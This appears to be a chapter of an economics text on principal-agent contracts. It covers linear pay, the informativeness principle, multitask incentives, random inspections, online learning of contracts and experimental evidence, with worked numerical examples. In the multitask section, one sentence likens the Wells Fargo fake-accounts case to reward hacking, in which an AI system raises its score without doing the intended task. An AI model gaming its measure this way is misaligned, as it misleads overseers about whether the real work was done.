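Economists suspected that linear pay was popular because it is robust long before they could show it. Holmström and Milgrom said so in 1987, while admitting that their model did not make the point well. In that model, the agent adjusts his effort continuously and his attitude to risk doesn't depend on his wealth. The best contract is linear in the final result, but Carroll attributes this to the agent facing the same problem at every moment. In 1978, Hurwicz and Shapiro had already derived linear sharing from a worst-case analysis. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* explains that they measured the principal's payoff as a fraction of the first best and assumed quadratic costs with an unknown parameter.

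Carroll's worst case needs only one unknown action, but that action could be almost anything. If the principal knows that any unknown action closely resembles a known one, Carroll's theorem no longer applies. The worst case also involves a free action that produces valuable output, which is unrealistic in most jobs. Carroll shows that linear pay is still optimal if the principal knows a minimum cost for each level of expected output and this minimum rises at a steady or increasing rate. If the minimum also depends on how variable the output is, the best contract can include a term in the square of the output.

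Theft is a more serious problem, because the model assumes that no action benefits the agent directly. If he could steal the output, there might be no contract that guaranteed the principal anything. A fixed share also does not address risk. When both sides care about risk in a known way, Carroll's argument leads to a contract that is linear in their utilities, not in money.

Carroll doubts that people who write contracts literally maximise a guarantee. He suggests that they can't write down the whole problem, so they settle for a contract that works reasonably well in a range of rough models. That is plausible, but it would explain the popularity of any simple contract that does so.

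For an ordinary job, the envelope may be a better argument than either theorem. The client can use it to find that a fixed share leaves her 3, and no contract can leave her more than the largest surplus, 4. So she can be sure, without knowing any of the probabilities, that a fixed share gets her at least three quarters of what the best contract would. In the four-action example above, a principal who ran the same check would find that she might be getting little more than a quarter, so it could be worth finding out the probabilities.

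## Choosing what to measure and when to inspect

So far the principal has taken the list of outcomes as given. She can often add to it, for instance by having an engineer listen to the machine, asking customers how the job went, or looking in on the agent while he works. These all cost money, so she needs to know which would improve the contract.

### The informativeness principle

The informativeness principle, from Holmström's 1979 paper, is that adding a signal y to the best contract based on the outcome x alone can make both sides better off if and only if y is informative. The signal can be anything else that both sides can observe. It is uninformative if, for a given x, the probability of each value of y is the same whichever action the agent took, so that P(x, y | i) = P(x | i) × g(y | x), with the same g for every action i.

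A signal can give information about effort or about luck, as Holmström explains in his Nobel lecture. A supervisor's report on the repairer is direct evidence of his effort. The breakdown record of a neighbouring factory helps show whether bad luck was involved, because a breakdown is weaker evidence that the repairer skimped if a heatwave stopped every machine in the district.

In the repair job, the owner pays about 67 when the machine runs all year, or 60 on average, and keeps 120. To see what an informative signal changes, suppose an engineer can now tell her whether a running machine is quiet or noisy.

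| | breaks down | runs, noisy | runs, quiet | cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hasty repair | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 10 |
| careful repair | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 30 |
| *likelihood ratio* | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | |

Running all year had a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The split divides that outcome into one with a ratio of 2 and one with a ratio of 0.5. The owner can now pay 50 for a quiet machine and nothing otherwise. Either kind of repair leaves the repairer 10 after costs, so he repairs carefully. She pays 40 on average and keeps 140, so the engineer is worth up to 20 to her.

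Tossing a coin for each running machine would also split the outcome in two, but the ratio would stay at 1.5 for both heads and tails. Dividing the website's hits into odd and even dates likewise leaves the ratios unchanged. If she paid only on heads, she would have to double the bonus to about 133, and it would still cost her 60 on average.

Even a very noisy signal is worth using in a contract with a risk-averse agent, despite the risk it adds. Holmström's proof starts from the best contract without the signal and shifts a little pay from one value of y to another, keeping the average cost at each x the same. For a small shift, the incentive improves in proportion to the shift's size, while the agent's loss from the extra risk grows with its square, so a small enough shift always gives a net gain.

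The gain can be small, however. In the restaurant example, hiring the recruiter costs the owner 5 on average when she cannot see his effort and 4 when she can. Suppose she also records whether the chef stays for three months. With effort, the recruiter has a 50 percent chance of finding a chef who stays and a 30 percent chance of finding one who leaves. Without effort, the chances are 10 and 30 percent. The best contract now pays 7.37 for a chef who stays, 4 for one who leaves and 0.05 for no chef, which costs 4.89 on average. A chef who leaves is equally likely with or without effort, so the recruiter gets 4 in that case, just as he would if the owner could see his effort.

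Under the principle, a contract should also ignore some information. In Holmström's insurance example, good locks make a burglary less likely but don't affect how much the burglar takes. Once a burglary has happened, the size of the loss is no further evidence about the locks, so the policyholder should pay a fixed deductible and the insurer should cover the rest.

### Informative signals with no value

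Suppose the engineer examines broken machines instead of running ones, and traces each breakdown to a loose bolt or a worn bearing. The probability of a breakdown from a loose bolt is 0.02 after a careful repair and 0.3 after a hasty one. For a worn bearing, the probabilities are 0.08 and 0.1. A loose bolt is 15 times as likely after a hasty repair, so it is much stronger evidence than noise. But this evidence is worth nothing to the owner if the repairer is risk-neutral and she can't fine him, because he already gets nothing when the machine breaks down. The highest likelihood ratio is still 1.5, so she pays the same 60.

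Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014) prove the general result for two levels of effort in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability*. A signal has value to the principal only if it changes the likelihood ratio at the outcomes where that ratio is highest, because she pays only for those outcomes. So limited liability, which makes a risk-neutral agent's hidden effort expensive, also prevents her from using much of the evidence about that effort.

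Under a debt contract, the manager gets nothing if output is below the face value and keeps every unit above it, so a signal can only change the face value. Chaigneau and colleagues show that it should do so only if it is informative about effort given that output exceeds the face value. For example, a failed audit should not change the face value if it happens only when output is already too low for the manager to earn anything. Their other example is a company whose fortunes depend on one drug trial. Market conditions affect how much the drug sells for, but they should not change the face value if the trial alone decides whether output exceeds it.

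Holmström noted in 1979 that an informative signal might not help a principal who restricts herself to a limited class of contracts. Limited liability is a common restriction of this kind, so these exceptions matter in practice. They also weaken the familiar complaint that boards must be careless if they reward executives for luck they could have filtered out.

The principle can also fail without any limit on payments. Holmström's proof relies on the first-order approach, which considers only small changes in effort. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, describe a researcher who might slack off or might spend the firm's money on a pet project. Recording his hours in the office helps to detect slacking. But if the pet project is the real temptation, he will be in the office anyway, working on the wrong thing, and the record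 is worth nothing. A signal that distinguishes the intended action from every alternative is much safer, but even that can fail:

| | success, signal A | success, signal B | failure, signal A | failure, signal B | cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| proper work | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| shortcut 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 5/16 | 5/16 | 0 |
| shortcut 2 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 5/16 | 5/16 | 0 |

Moving pay from a success with signal A to a success with signal B makes shortcut 1 less attractive but shortcut 2 more attractive by the same amount. The best contract for a risk-averse agent therefore ignores the signal. This result requires the two effects to be exactly equal, and Chaigneau and colleagues prove that almost any change in the numbers would break the tie. The office-hours failure is the one to worry about because it doesn't depend on a tie.

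### When the principal can measure only part of the job

The contracts discussed so far reward a single kind of effort. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies an agent with several tasks, some of which the principal can't measure. Its leading example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

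In the two-task version, the agent spends e_1 hours on the measured task and e_2 on the unmeasured one, at a personal cost C(e_1, e_2). The principal gets a benefit B(e_1, e_2) but observes only e_1 plus some noise. She pays a salary plus α for each measured unit. The agent works on the measured task until another hour would cost him α, and on the unmeasured task until another hour would cost him anything. If he enjoys working up to a point, he does some unmeasured work even for a flat salary. If the tasks compete for his time, a bonus for the measured task leads him to spend more hours on it, which raises the cost of each additional hour on the unmeasured task, so he spends less time there.

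Suppose a teacher on a flat salary spends 20 hours a week on test skills and 20 on reasoning and writing. Changing these by d_1 and d_2 hours costs her d_1²/2 + d_2²/2 + d_1d_2/2. An hour on test skills is worth 4 to the school, and an hour on reasoning and writing is worth 12. To rule out risk as an explanation, assume that she is risk-neutral and that the school measures the hours on test skills exactly. A bonus of α per hour on test skills adds 4α/3 hours to test skills and takes 2α/3 hours from reasoning and writing.

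| bonus per hour | test skills | reasoning and writing | value to school | cost to teacher | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 320 | 0 | 320 |
| 1.5 | 22 | 19 | 316 | 1.5 | 314.5 |
| 3 | 24 | 18 | 312 | 6 | 306 |

The school can adjust the salary to leave the teacher as well off as before, so it does best with a bonus of zero, where the total is largest. At a bonus of 3, she works two more hours each week and the school gets 8 less.

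Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus is

α = (B_1 − B_2 C_12/C_22) / (1 + rσ²(C_11 − C_12²/C_22)).

B_1 and B_2 are the values of one more hour on each task. Double subscripts on C denote second derivatives, so C_12 measures how much an hour on one task raises the cost of an hour on the other. The agent's risk aversion is r, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The numerator is the value of an extra measured hour minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. For the teacher, it is 4 − 12 × 1/2 = −2, so the school would like to penalise good test results. But she could avoid the penalty by letting her pupils do badly, so the school's best option is a flat salary. The best bonus would be 2 if the unmeasured hours were worth only 4, and 4 if the two tasks didn't compete.

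Their result for home renovation is more extreme. A builder divides his time between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and being courteous and attending to detail, which she can't. He cares how many hours he works but not how he divides them, and the job is worthless to her unless he spends some time on the unmeasured tasks. On a flat fee, he is willing to divide his time as she likes. With any bonus for punctuality, he puts all his time into finishing early. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if he is risk-neutral.

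Holmström and Milgrom use this to explain why penalties for delay are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality, and rare in home renovation. They admit that another plausible explanation is that homeowners keep changing the design. They also cite evidence that electronics companies were more likely to employ their own sales staff than to use independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. That fits the model but doesn't test it directly. The sudden switch in the builder's behaviour comes from assuming that he is completely indifferent between tasks. A builder with any pride in his work would respond more like the teacher.

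An agent may also be able to raise the measure in ways that are worth nothing to the principal. Holmström's lecture gives the example of Wells Fargo, where some branch managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. Reward hacking, in which an AI system raises its score without doing the intended task, is a similar problem.

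Besides weakening the bonus, the principal can split the job, giving one person the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and another the rest for a flat wage. Holmström and Milgrom find that this is better than giving two identical workers the same mix of tasks. She can also forbid competing activities, which makes sense mainly when she can't reward the work she wants. A salesman on commission can be allowed to run errands during office hours because he loses sales while he does, but an official on a fixed salary has no such incentive to return to work.

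### Paying to inspect the action

In *Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024), the principal can pay to inspect the agent's action. She recommends an action, promises a payment for success and commits to a probability of inspection. If an inspection shows that the agent took a different action, she withholds the payment. In the paper's example, success is worth 1 to her, and checking whether the agent did good work costs her 0.1.

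| | chance of success | cost to agent |
|---|---|---|
| opt out | 0.1 | 0 |
| basic work | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| good work | 1 | 0.35 |

Without inspections, the principal must pay 0.5 for success to get good work, which leaves her 0.5. If she always inspects, she can pay 0.35, just enough to cover the agent's cost, and keep 0.55 after paying for the inspection. She does better still by inspecting one time in three and paying 0.375, which leaves her about 0.592. Good work then leaves the agent 0.025. Basic work succeeds half the time and escapes inspection two times in three, so it also leaves him 0.375 × 1/2 × 2/3 − 0.1 = 0.025. Opting out leaves him the same amount.

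The paper's scheme pays 0.35 and inspects three times in seven, for a slightly higher payoff of 0.607. It doesn't quite work, because an agent who opts out still succeeds one time in ten, so he expects to gain 0.02 by opting out and nothing by doing good work. Correcting this doesn't change the ranking of the three policies.

Ezra and colleagues let inspections reduce the agent's pay but never raise it. If the principal could pay the agent only when she inspected him, she could inspect one time in a million, pay him a million times his cost when she did, and keep almost the whole surplus. That scheme requires an agent who doesn't mind almost never being paid.

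Random inspection also depends on the principal's commitment to carry it out. An agent who expects inspections does good work, so the principal pays 0.1 for each inspection and learns nothing new. She would rather skip them, and if the agent realises that she will, the threat of inspection no longer works.

The best time to inspect depends on what pay the principal can still take away. Holmström's 1979 paper suggests inspecting only after bad outcomes, which saves money and makes sense if the agent still receives a wage in those cases that the principal can cut. Under limited liability, if the agent already gets nothing for failure, there is no pay left to cut, so the principal should inspect successes instead. In the repair job, this means visiting the machines that are still running.

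She could also buy a better signal of the outcome. Suppose a test of the finished product always passes good work but fails 40 percent of the successes that come from basic work or opting out. If she used it five times in six, it would catch a third of those successes, the same share as inspecting one time in three. The agent would face the same incentives, so she could again pay 0.375. The inspections cost 0.033 per job on average, so testing is cheaper if each test costs less than 0.04. A cheap test that misses most bad work can therefore be better than a perfect inspection. A client who buys AI output could compare a quick automatic check with an expert review in the same way.

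The comparison changes if the test sometimes fails good work. A risk-neutral agent would then need a larger payment for passing, and a risk-averse one would also need compensation for the risk. Inspections in Ezra and colleagues' model never make mistakes, an assumption that favors inspection.

Making an existing measure more precise can be worth little. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) considers a risk-neutral agent who is paid the amount by which measured performance exceeds a threshold, and nothing if it falls short. Less noise saves the principal money because she makes fewer payments for lucky results. But if the agent is easy to motivate, she will have set the threshold so high that he needs both effort and luck to reach it. Less noise then reduces what he gains from effort, so she has to lower the threshold to keep him working. The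 easier he is to motivate, the more of the saving this offsets, and the gain from precision falls towards zero.

When the agent has several tasks, the principal also has to consider what to inspect. Counting a factory worker's output more accurately does not protect its quality, and may tempt the owner to raise the piece rate. Holmström and Milgrom observe that piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and that factories that use them often check quality carefully as well.

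## Contracting when the distributions must be learned

The payments (0, 0, 3) are the best for the web designer's job if thorough work produces a hit with probability 5/6, or about 0.833. If the true probability is 0.80, thorough work leaves the designer 0.8 × 3 − 2 = 0.4, while ordinary work leaves him 0.5. He therefore does ordinary work, and the client gets 2.5 instead of the 3.5 she expected. Most of this loss comes from basing the payments on the wrong probability, because a client who knew the true one would have paid 3.33 for a hit and kept 3.13.

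A client who doubts her table can add a safety margin by paying more than 3 for a hit:

| payment for a hit | lowest chance of a hit at which he still does thorough work | client keeps if the chance is 0.833 | client keeps if it is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.833 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 3.33 | 0.80 | 3.22 | 3.13 |
| 3.6 | 0.778 | 3 | 2.92 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 2.67 | 2.6 |

Paying a bonus of 3.33 costs her 0.28 if the table is right and saves her 0.63 if the chance is only 0.80. If those are the only two possibilities, the higher bonus is worth paying when she thinks the 0.80 figure is more than about 30 percent likely to be correct. If the table is right, a bonus above 3.6 would leave her with less than the 3 she could get from ordinary work.

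Better data would let her use a smaller margin. To estimate the chance of a hit from thorough work to within 0.033, with 95 percent confidence, she would need about 500 websites that she knows were built thoroughly. The same precision for ordinary work would take about 900.

### What past results leave out

The client is unlikely to have such records. If she has always paid (0, 1, 3), every website she owns came from ordinary work. She could estimate the second row of the table very precisely from a thousand results, but she would learn nothing about the third. Her records would also lack the gimmick that she once left out of her table, which would appear only after she switched to (0, 0, 3).

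Another problem with records from several designers is that they don't show who did which kind of work. If 60 percent of the designers did ordinary work and 40 percent did thorough work, about 63 percent of the websites would be hits. The share would be the same if every designer had done the same kind of work, with a 63 percent chance of a hit. To set her payments, the client needs to know the chance of a hit for each kind of work, and she can't work that out from the overall share.

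Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways of getting data in *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?* In an action query, the principal names an action and sees a result drawn from that action's outcome distribution, as she would from old projects on which someone recorded what the agent did. In a contract query, she sets only the payments and sees a result of whatever action the agent then chose. Inspections can turn contract queries into action queries, since they reveal which action the agent took.

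Without labels, the client can still learn by varying the contract. Suppose she deals with one designer and slowly raises the payment for a hit from zero, paying nothing otherwise. He declines until the payment reaches 2, does ordinary work until it reaches 3, and does thorough work after that. She sees the hit rate jump from 0 to 1/2 and then to 5/6. She can work out his costs from the payments at which the rate jumps. At a payment of 2, his expected payment for ordinary work just covers its cost, so that cost is 2 × 1/2 = 1. At a payment of 3, thorough work raises his expected payment by 3 × 1/3 = 1, so it costs 1 more than ordinary work. But she learns nothing about an action that is never his best choice under the contracts she tries.

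### Trials and instruments

With many agents, the principal can assign contracts at random, so that differences in ability don't distort the comparison.

*A/B Contracts* (Georgiadis and Powell, 2022) gives the example of a company that pays teenagers a piece rate for selling knife sets door to door. Suppose the company makes 40 on each set before pay, the piece rate is 10 and the average seller sells 20 sets. Raising the rate to 11 costs an extra 20 per seller on existing sales, and each additional sale brings in 29, so the raise pays for itself if average sales go up by about 0.7 of a set. Sales records under the old rate can't show whether average sales will rise that much. A trial of the new rate can, and the company doesn't need to know anyone's effort costs to run it.

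Their main result extends this to contracts of any shape. A single trial of two contracts is enough to predict the effect of any small change to the existing one, provided that the principal knows how the agents value money and the first-order approach is valid. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Comparing results under the two contracts shows which levels of output become more likely when agents work harder.
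2. With this information, the principal can calculate how much the trial contract raised the reward for a little extra effort, and so how strongly agents respond to such a reward.
3. She can then calculate how much any other small change would raise it, and predict the response.

Larger changes require stronger assumptions about how costs and probabilities vary with effort.

Georgiadis and Powell tested the method on an experiment in which people did a simple task for various piece rates and bonuses. Using trials of two piece rates, the method predicted average performance under other piece rates with an error of 0.66 percent. The error was 2.28 percent when it predicted performance under bonuses from piece rates, or the reverse, compared with an average difference in performance of 6.4 percent between the treatments. Nobody worked under the improved contracts, but a model fitted to the data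 estimated that they would achieve about 68 percent of the possible gain in profit. The estimate for a second experiment, which used data entry, was about 75 percent.

The method depends on agents who adjust their effort smoothly. A trial that compared bonuses of 2.5 and 2.9 for the web designer would find no difference, because he does ordinary work under both. The client might conclude that bonuses don't affect him, even though raising the bonus by another 0.1 would have been enough to change his effort.

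Zuo (2026), in *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments*, considers a principal who doesn't know how much each of an agent's tasks is worth to her. She sees a noisy measure of his effort on each task and her own total benefit. An ordinary regression of the benefit on the measures misestimates the tasks' values, because part of the variation in the measures is noise that doesn't affect the benefit. If half the variation in a single measure is noise, the estimate is only half the task's true value.

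The principal can solve this problem by using the contract as an instrument, something that changes the agent's effort but is unrelated to the noise. Suppose there is one task, and she randomly assigns a pay rate of 1 or 2. At the lower rate, measured effort averages 10 and her benefit averages 50; at the higher rate, effort averages 14 and her benefit averages 70. The noise averages out in both groups, so a unit of effort is worth (70 − 50)/(14 − 10) = 5. With several tasks, she needs contracts that vary in as many directions as there are tasks.

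This recovers neither the distribution matrix nor the agent's costs. It is still enough to find the best linear contract, because Zuo assumes that multiplying every effort by ρ multiplies the total cost by ρ^k, with the same known k for all agents. That contract pays each task's value divided by k, which is 2.5 per unit in the example if k is 2. A second, independent measure of the same effort, such as another customer's rating, can serve as the instrument instead. Two ratings that share an error, perhaps because both customers disliked the weather, would not work. If the second measure is independent and agents differ enough in their talents, the principal can learn without experimenting on purpose.

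Unmeasured effort is harder to deal with. In the teacher's case, a randomised bonus would put the value of an hour on test skills at −2 instead of 4, because the estimate would include the loss of the reasoning and writing that the hour displaces. In this case −2 is the right number for setting the bonus, even though it misstates the value of the test skills themselves.

### Learning while paying

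Trials cost money, because some agents work under bad contracts. Online learning counts that cost. In Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2022), *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design*, the principal posts a contract in each round, a new agent responds with his best action, and she sees only the outcome before posting the next one. The agents may differ, but they all come from one unknown distribution. Their regret measure compares her with a principal who had posted the best single contract from the start:

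regret = T × U* − (U_1 + … + U_T).

T is the number of rounds, U* is the principal's expected payoff per round from the best contract, and U_s is her expected payoff from the contract she uses in round s. If the web designer's client pays (0, 1, 3) for 100 jobs and then switches to (0, 0, 3), her regret reaches 100 × 1.5 = 150 and then stops growing. Whenever regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

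Zhu and colleagues scale rewards and payments to lie between 0 and 1. For general contracts with m outcomes, their method has regret of at most about √m × T^(1 − 1/(2m+1)) over T rounds, and they stated that no method could beat T^(1 − 1/(m+2)) in the worst case. For linear contracts, regret grows as T^(2/3), whatever the number of outcomes. These rates omit logarithmic factors. At these rates, with ten outcomes, halving the average regret per round takes about two million times as many rounds for general contracts and eight times as many for linear contracts.

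The difference arises because the client loses little by offering a fixed share that is slightly too high. She can therefore try a grid of shares, knowing that the grid point just above the best share is nearly as good. A general contract has no equally simple rule for overpaying safely. Starting from (0, 0, 3), paying an extra 0.01 for a modest success makes the designer switch to ordinary work, which costs the client about 1.

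Every contract has one safe direction of change, which is to add to each payment a small share of what the principal keeps from that outcome. Under the contract (0, 0, 3), the client keeps (0, 1, 4), so adding 5 percent of that gives (0, 0.05, 3.2). The designer now strictly prefers thorough work, and the client keeps 3.325 on average. If the addition makes an agent switch actions, the new action would have left the principal more under the old payments, so she loses at most the share she gave away. For a linear contract, this change is the same as raising the agent's share. Linear contracts therefore all lie along a safe direction, whereas a principal searching among general contracts has to explore many other directions. Zhu and colleagues cover these with narrow cones of contracts, each pointing in its own safe direction.

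In September 2026, Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong found the exact rate for general contracts, T^(m/(m+1)), in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*. With ten outcomes, halving the average loss takes about 2,000 times as many rounds, rather than two million. The new rate is below the lower limit that Zhu and colleagues stated, so that limit can't be right if m counts every outcome. Ai and colleagues found that the earlier proof uses one more outcome than the theorem counts. The proof also has a gap when there are more than two outcomes, because it treats the agent's losses on different outcomes separately when they add up.

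In their own worst case, the agent has an action with a slightly lower cost than expected, which he takes only under a small region of contracts. Only the m − 1 differences between payments affect his choice. To keep the loss to ε per round, the principal must therefore search about (1/ε)^(m−1) separate regions. Each takes about 1/ε² rounds to check for the action, so the search takes about (1/ε)^(m+1) rounds in all. With linear contracts there are only about 1/ε shares to try, so about (1/ε)³ rounds are enough.

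Each additional outcome multiplies the worst-case learning time by 1/ε. So a principal who has to learn the probabilities may do better with fewer categories of results, even though finer categories would never hurt a principal who already knew them.

### Cases that take less data

The worst case needs a very large number of actions, and most jobs are easier. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, study a principal who knows the outcome probabilities of an agent's two actions but not the agent's cost of effort. Over T rounds, regret grows only as √T if this cost stays the same and as T^(2/3) if it changes arbitrarily. Neither rate depends on the number of outcomes.

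When costs are fixed, their method is a binary search. In the machine repair job, the owner knows that careful repairs succeed 90 percent of the time and careless ones 60 percent, but she doesn't know the repairer's costs. She tries a bonus of 100 on 50 machines, sees that about 45 survive, and concludes that the repairs were careful. With a bonus of 50, only about 30 survive, which suggests careless repairs, so she tries 75, then 62.5, then 68.75, each on 50 machines. After 250 repairs, she knows that the lowest bonus that gets careful repairs is between 62.5 and 68.75. Paying 68.75 from then on leaves her about 118 per machine, compared with the 120 she could get if she knew his costs.

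If the principal knows neither the probabilities nor the costs, it still helps if the agent has few actions. In *Learning Optimal Contracts*, Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023) achieve regret that grows as T^(4/5) when the number of actions is fixed. With more than four outcomes, this is slower growth than the general rate. But Poiani and colleagues give the full bound as m^n × T^(4/5) for m outcomes and n actions, and m^n is ten billion when there are ten of each.

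Chen and colleagues allow infinitely many actions but assume stochastic dominance and diminishing returns to effort. Their algorithm posts threshold contracts with various levels and bonuses, and the responses show how the chance of reaching each level rises with the agent's cost. Each of these curves flattens as cost rises, so a limited number of points describes it well. The number of rounds is polynomial in m, whereas the general problem requires exponentially many. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024) also uses diminishing returns to get a polynomial number of rounds when all agents are identical. But a polynomial number can still be impractical. Poiani and colleagues put the regret of Chen's method at about T^(20/21), so each halving of the average loss takes about two million times as many rounds. The general rate grows more slowly when there are fewer than 20 outcomes.

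The requirements fall much further if the principal can see complete profiles of some agents. In *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2024), each sample is an agent's full type, with all his costs and outcome probabilities. The principal wants one contract that does well on average across the population. The pseudo-dimension measures how flexible a class of contracts is, and so how easily she could overfit a contract to her sample. It is the largest number of agents for whom one can set target payoffs such that, for every subset of them, some contract in the class meets the targets for exactly that subset.

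With n actions and m outcomes, the pseudo-dimension is about log n for linear contracts and m log n for contracts with payments between 0 and 1. To come within ε of the best contract in the class, the principal needs roughly 1/ε² samples for linear contracts and m/ε² for bounded ones. Høgsgaard (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts*, proves that the number of samples needed for linear contracts depends on neither n nor m. The constants in the proof, which Høgsgaard did not try to reduce, are large. With these constants, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 95 percent confidence takes about three million sampled agents.

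Learning about a population of known types thus takes far less data than learning what a single agent's actions do. With ten outcomes and an error of 0.1, and ignoring constants, the formulas give about a thousand profiles for the population and a hundred billion rounds for the single agent. A company that already had a thousand complete profiles would start with most of the data it needed to learn about the population.

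If payments have no upper limit, no finite number of samples is enough, even with full profiles. A contract that pays 2,000 for a rare design award, for example, depends on the odds of an outcome that may barely appear in a sample. Capping payments avoids this problem, but Chen and colleagues prove that capped contracts can't guarantee any fixed fraction of what the best contract would earn. In the web designer example, however, the client would lose only 0.5 by ruling out the award payment.

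## How far people behave as the model predicts

The calculations assume an agent who takes whichever action leaves him the most after costs, and a principal who can work out the best contract to offer him. These assumptions lead to three predictions that researchers can test separately: agents choose little effort when effort is hidden and pay is flat, they choose more when pay depends on outcomes, and principals offer contracts close to the computed optimum. The evidence is good for the first two and mixed for the third.

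### A job with known odds

In most workplaces, no outsider knows F or c. In a laboratory, the experimenter can set both. Hoppe and Schmitz (2018), in *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility*, recruited 754 students in Cologne, paired them anonymously as principals and agents, and gave each pair this job once:

| | revenue 14 | revenue 26 | cost to agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| low effort | 1 | 0 | 0 |
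| high effort | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4 |

The instructions avoided loaded words and called high effort "rolling a die". The two players took turns making offers on the contract, and each got 5 if they failed to agree. The experiment had eight versions, with about 47 pairs in each. The versions differed in whether effort was hidden or fixed by the contract, whether pay could depend on revenue, and whether the players could send each other messages.

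High effort adds 10 to expected revenue and costs the agent 4, so it is worth doing. Under flat pay, an agent whose effort is hidden saves 4 by choosing low effort. If pay can depend on revenue, he should choose high effort when the payment for revenue of 26 exceeds the payment for 14 by at least 4.8, because high effort raises the chance of 26 by 5/6, and 5/6 × 4.8 = 4. The table shows the share of pairs that ended up with high effort.

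| | effort hidden | effort fixed by contract |
|---|---|---|
| flat pay, no messages | 6% | 70% |
| flat pay, messages | 40% | 65% |
| pay by revenue, no messages | 61% | 81% |
| pay by revenue, messages | 81% | 87% |

When effort was hidden and there were no messages, flat pay led to high effort in only 3 of 47 pairs. Letting pay depend on revenue raised that share tenfold. Individual choices also followed the 4.8 rule closely. Of the 32 agents whose contracts met the rule, 27 worked, and of the 11 whose contracts did not, 10 shirked.

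The right-hand column shows that even pairs who could write effort into the contract often settled for low effort. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that some principals didn't want to bear all the risk, as they do under flat pay. Without this comparison, we would blame hidden effort for failures that have another cause.

When pay depended on revenue, hiding effort still lowered the share from 81 to 61 percent. With messages, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Hoppe and Schmitz think principals doubted whether agents would see that working was in their own interest, and that agents used the messages to reassure them. Messages also helped a great deal under flat pay, which is harder to explain because an agent on flat pay gains nothing by working.

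### What principals offer

About three quarters of the revenue-based contracts that pairs agreed on without messages were incentive compatible. The most common one paid the agent 7 for low revenue and 15 for high revenue. If he worked, he could expect 9.67 after costs and the principal 10.33, close to the equal split that theory predicts for two equally strong bargainers. If he shirked, each got 7. But an optimal contract was easy to reach, because any contract with a large enough gap between the two payments and the right average payment would have been optimal.

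Keser and Willinger (2000), in *Principals' principles when agents' actions are hidden*, found that agents tended to maximise their expected profit, while principals departed from the theory. The principals' contracts followed three rules: the agent earns at least as much for the better outcome as for the worse one, never risks a loss, and makes no more profit than the principal.

Those rules would change the web designer's contract. Under (0, 0, 3), a thorough designer loses 2 whenever the website is only a modest success. To protect him from that loss and still induce thorough work, the client would have to pay at least (0, 2, 5). That would leave him 2.5 and her 1.5, which breaks the third rule. She could follow all three rules by offering (0, 1, 1) for ordinary work. Most people would find that contract more reasonable, but it would leave her 3 instead of 3.5.

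In *Fairness and Contract Design*, Fehr, Klein and Schmidt (2005) let principals choose between types of contract. Students in Munich played ten rounds, each with a new partner. The agent chose an effort from 1 to 10, which cost the agent between 0 and 20 tokens and earned the principal 10 tokens per unit. Under an incentive contract, the principal paid 10 for a check that exposed shirking one time in three, and could then fine the agent up to 13. The maximum fine has an expected value of 4.33, which is enough to enforce an effort of 4, at a cost to the agent of 4, but no higher effort. Self-interested players would agree on that effort and a wage of 4, leaving the principal 26.

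In one treatment, principals chose between the incentive contract and a trust contract, which offered a fixed wage with a request for effort. They moved towards the incentive contract, as the theory predicts, and chose it more than 80 percent of the time in the last three rounds. In the first round, principals asked for an effort that the fine could enforce in only a tenth of the incentive contracts, but by the tenth round they did so in 64 percent. Principals who asked for more effort than the fine could enforce lost 7.6 tokens on average, while those who didn't gained 8.6, a third of the predicted amount.

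Principals earned less than predicted partly because they offered higher wages than they needed to, and partly because 12 of the 47 agents who accepted an enforceable contract shirked anyway. Fehr and colleagues see this as a sign that fairness mattered. Carelessness could also explain some of the shirking, since an agent asked for an effort of 4 gained only a third of a token, or about 3 euro cents, by complying.

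In another treatment, principals could also promise an unenforceable bonus. A selfish principal would never pay it, so a selfish agent would not work for it. Yet from the sixth round onwards, about nine in ten contracts were bonus contracts. Principals earned an average of 27 tokens from bonus contracts and lost an average of 9 from incentive contracts. Many principals broke their promise, but the average bonus was zero for the lowest efforts and about 30 tokens for the highest, which made working worthwhile.

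In that treatment, the computed optimum was a poor guide to what principals offered and to what they should have offered. But the principal could see the agent's effort, even though the courts couldn't verify it. A factory owner who never learns how carefully a repairer worked can't reward that care in this way.

### More effort or different workers

The laboratory stakes were small, and the students had no job to lose. Field studies have a different problem, because a new pay scheme can change who does the work as well as how hard they work.

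Shearer (2004), in *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, compared the output of the same nine tree planters in British Columbia under piece rates and a fixed wage. Their employer normally paid them by the tree. For the experiment, they spent half their days on each scheme, in an order set at random for each block of land, and didn't know they were being studied. Over 120 planting days, they averaged 1,256 trees a day on piece rates and 1,037 on fixed wages, a gain of about 20 percent. All nine averaged more on piece rates, though one planter gained only 15 trees a day and another gained 407.

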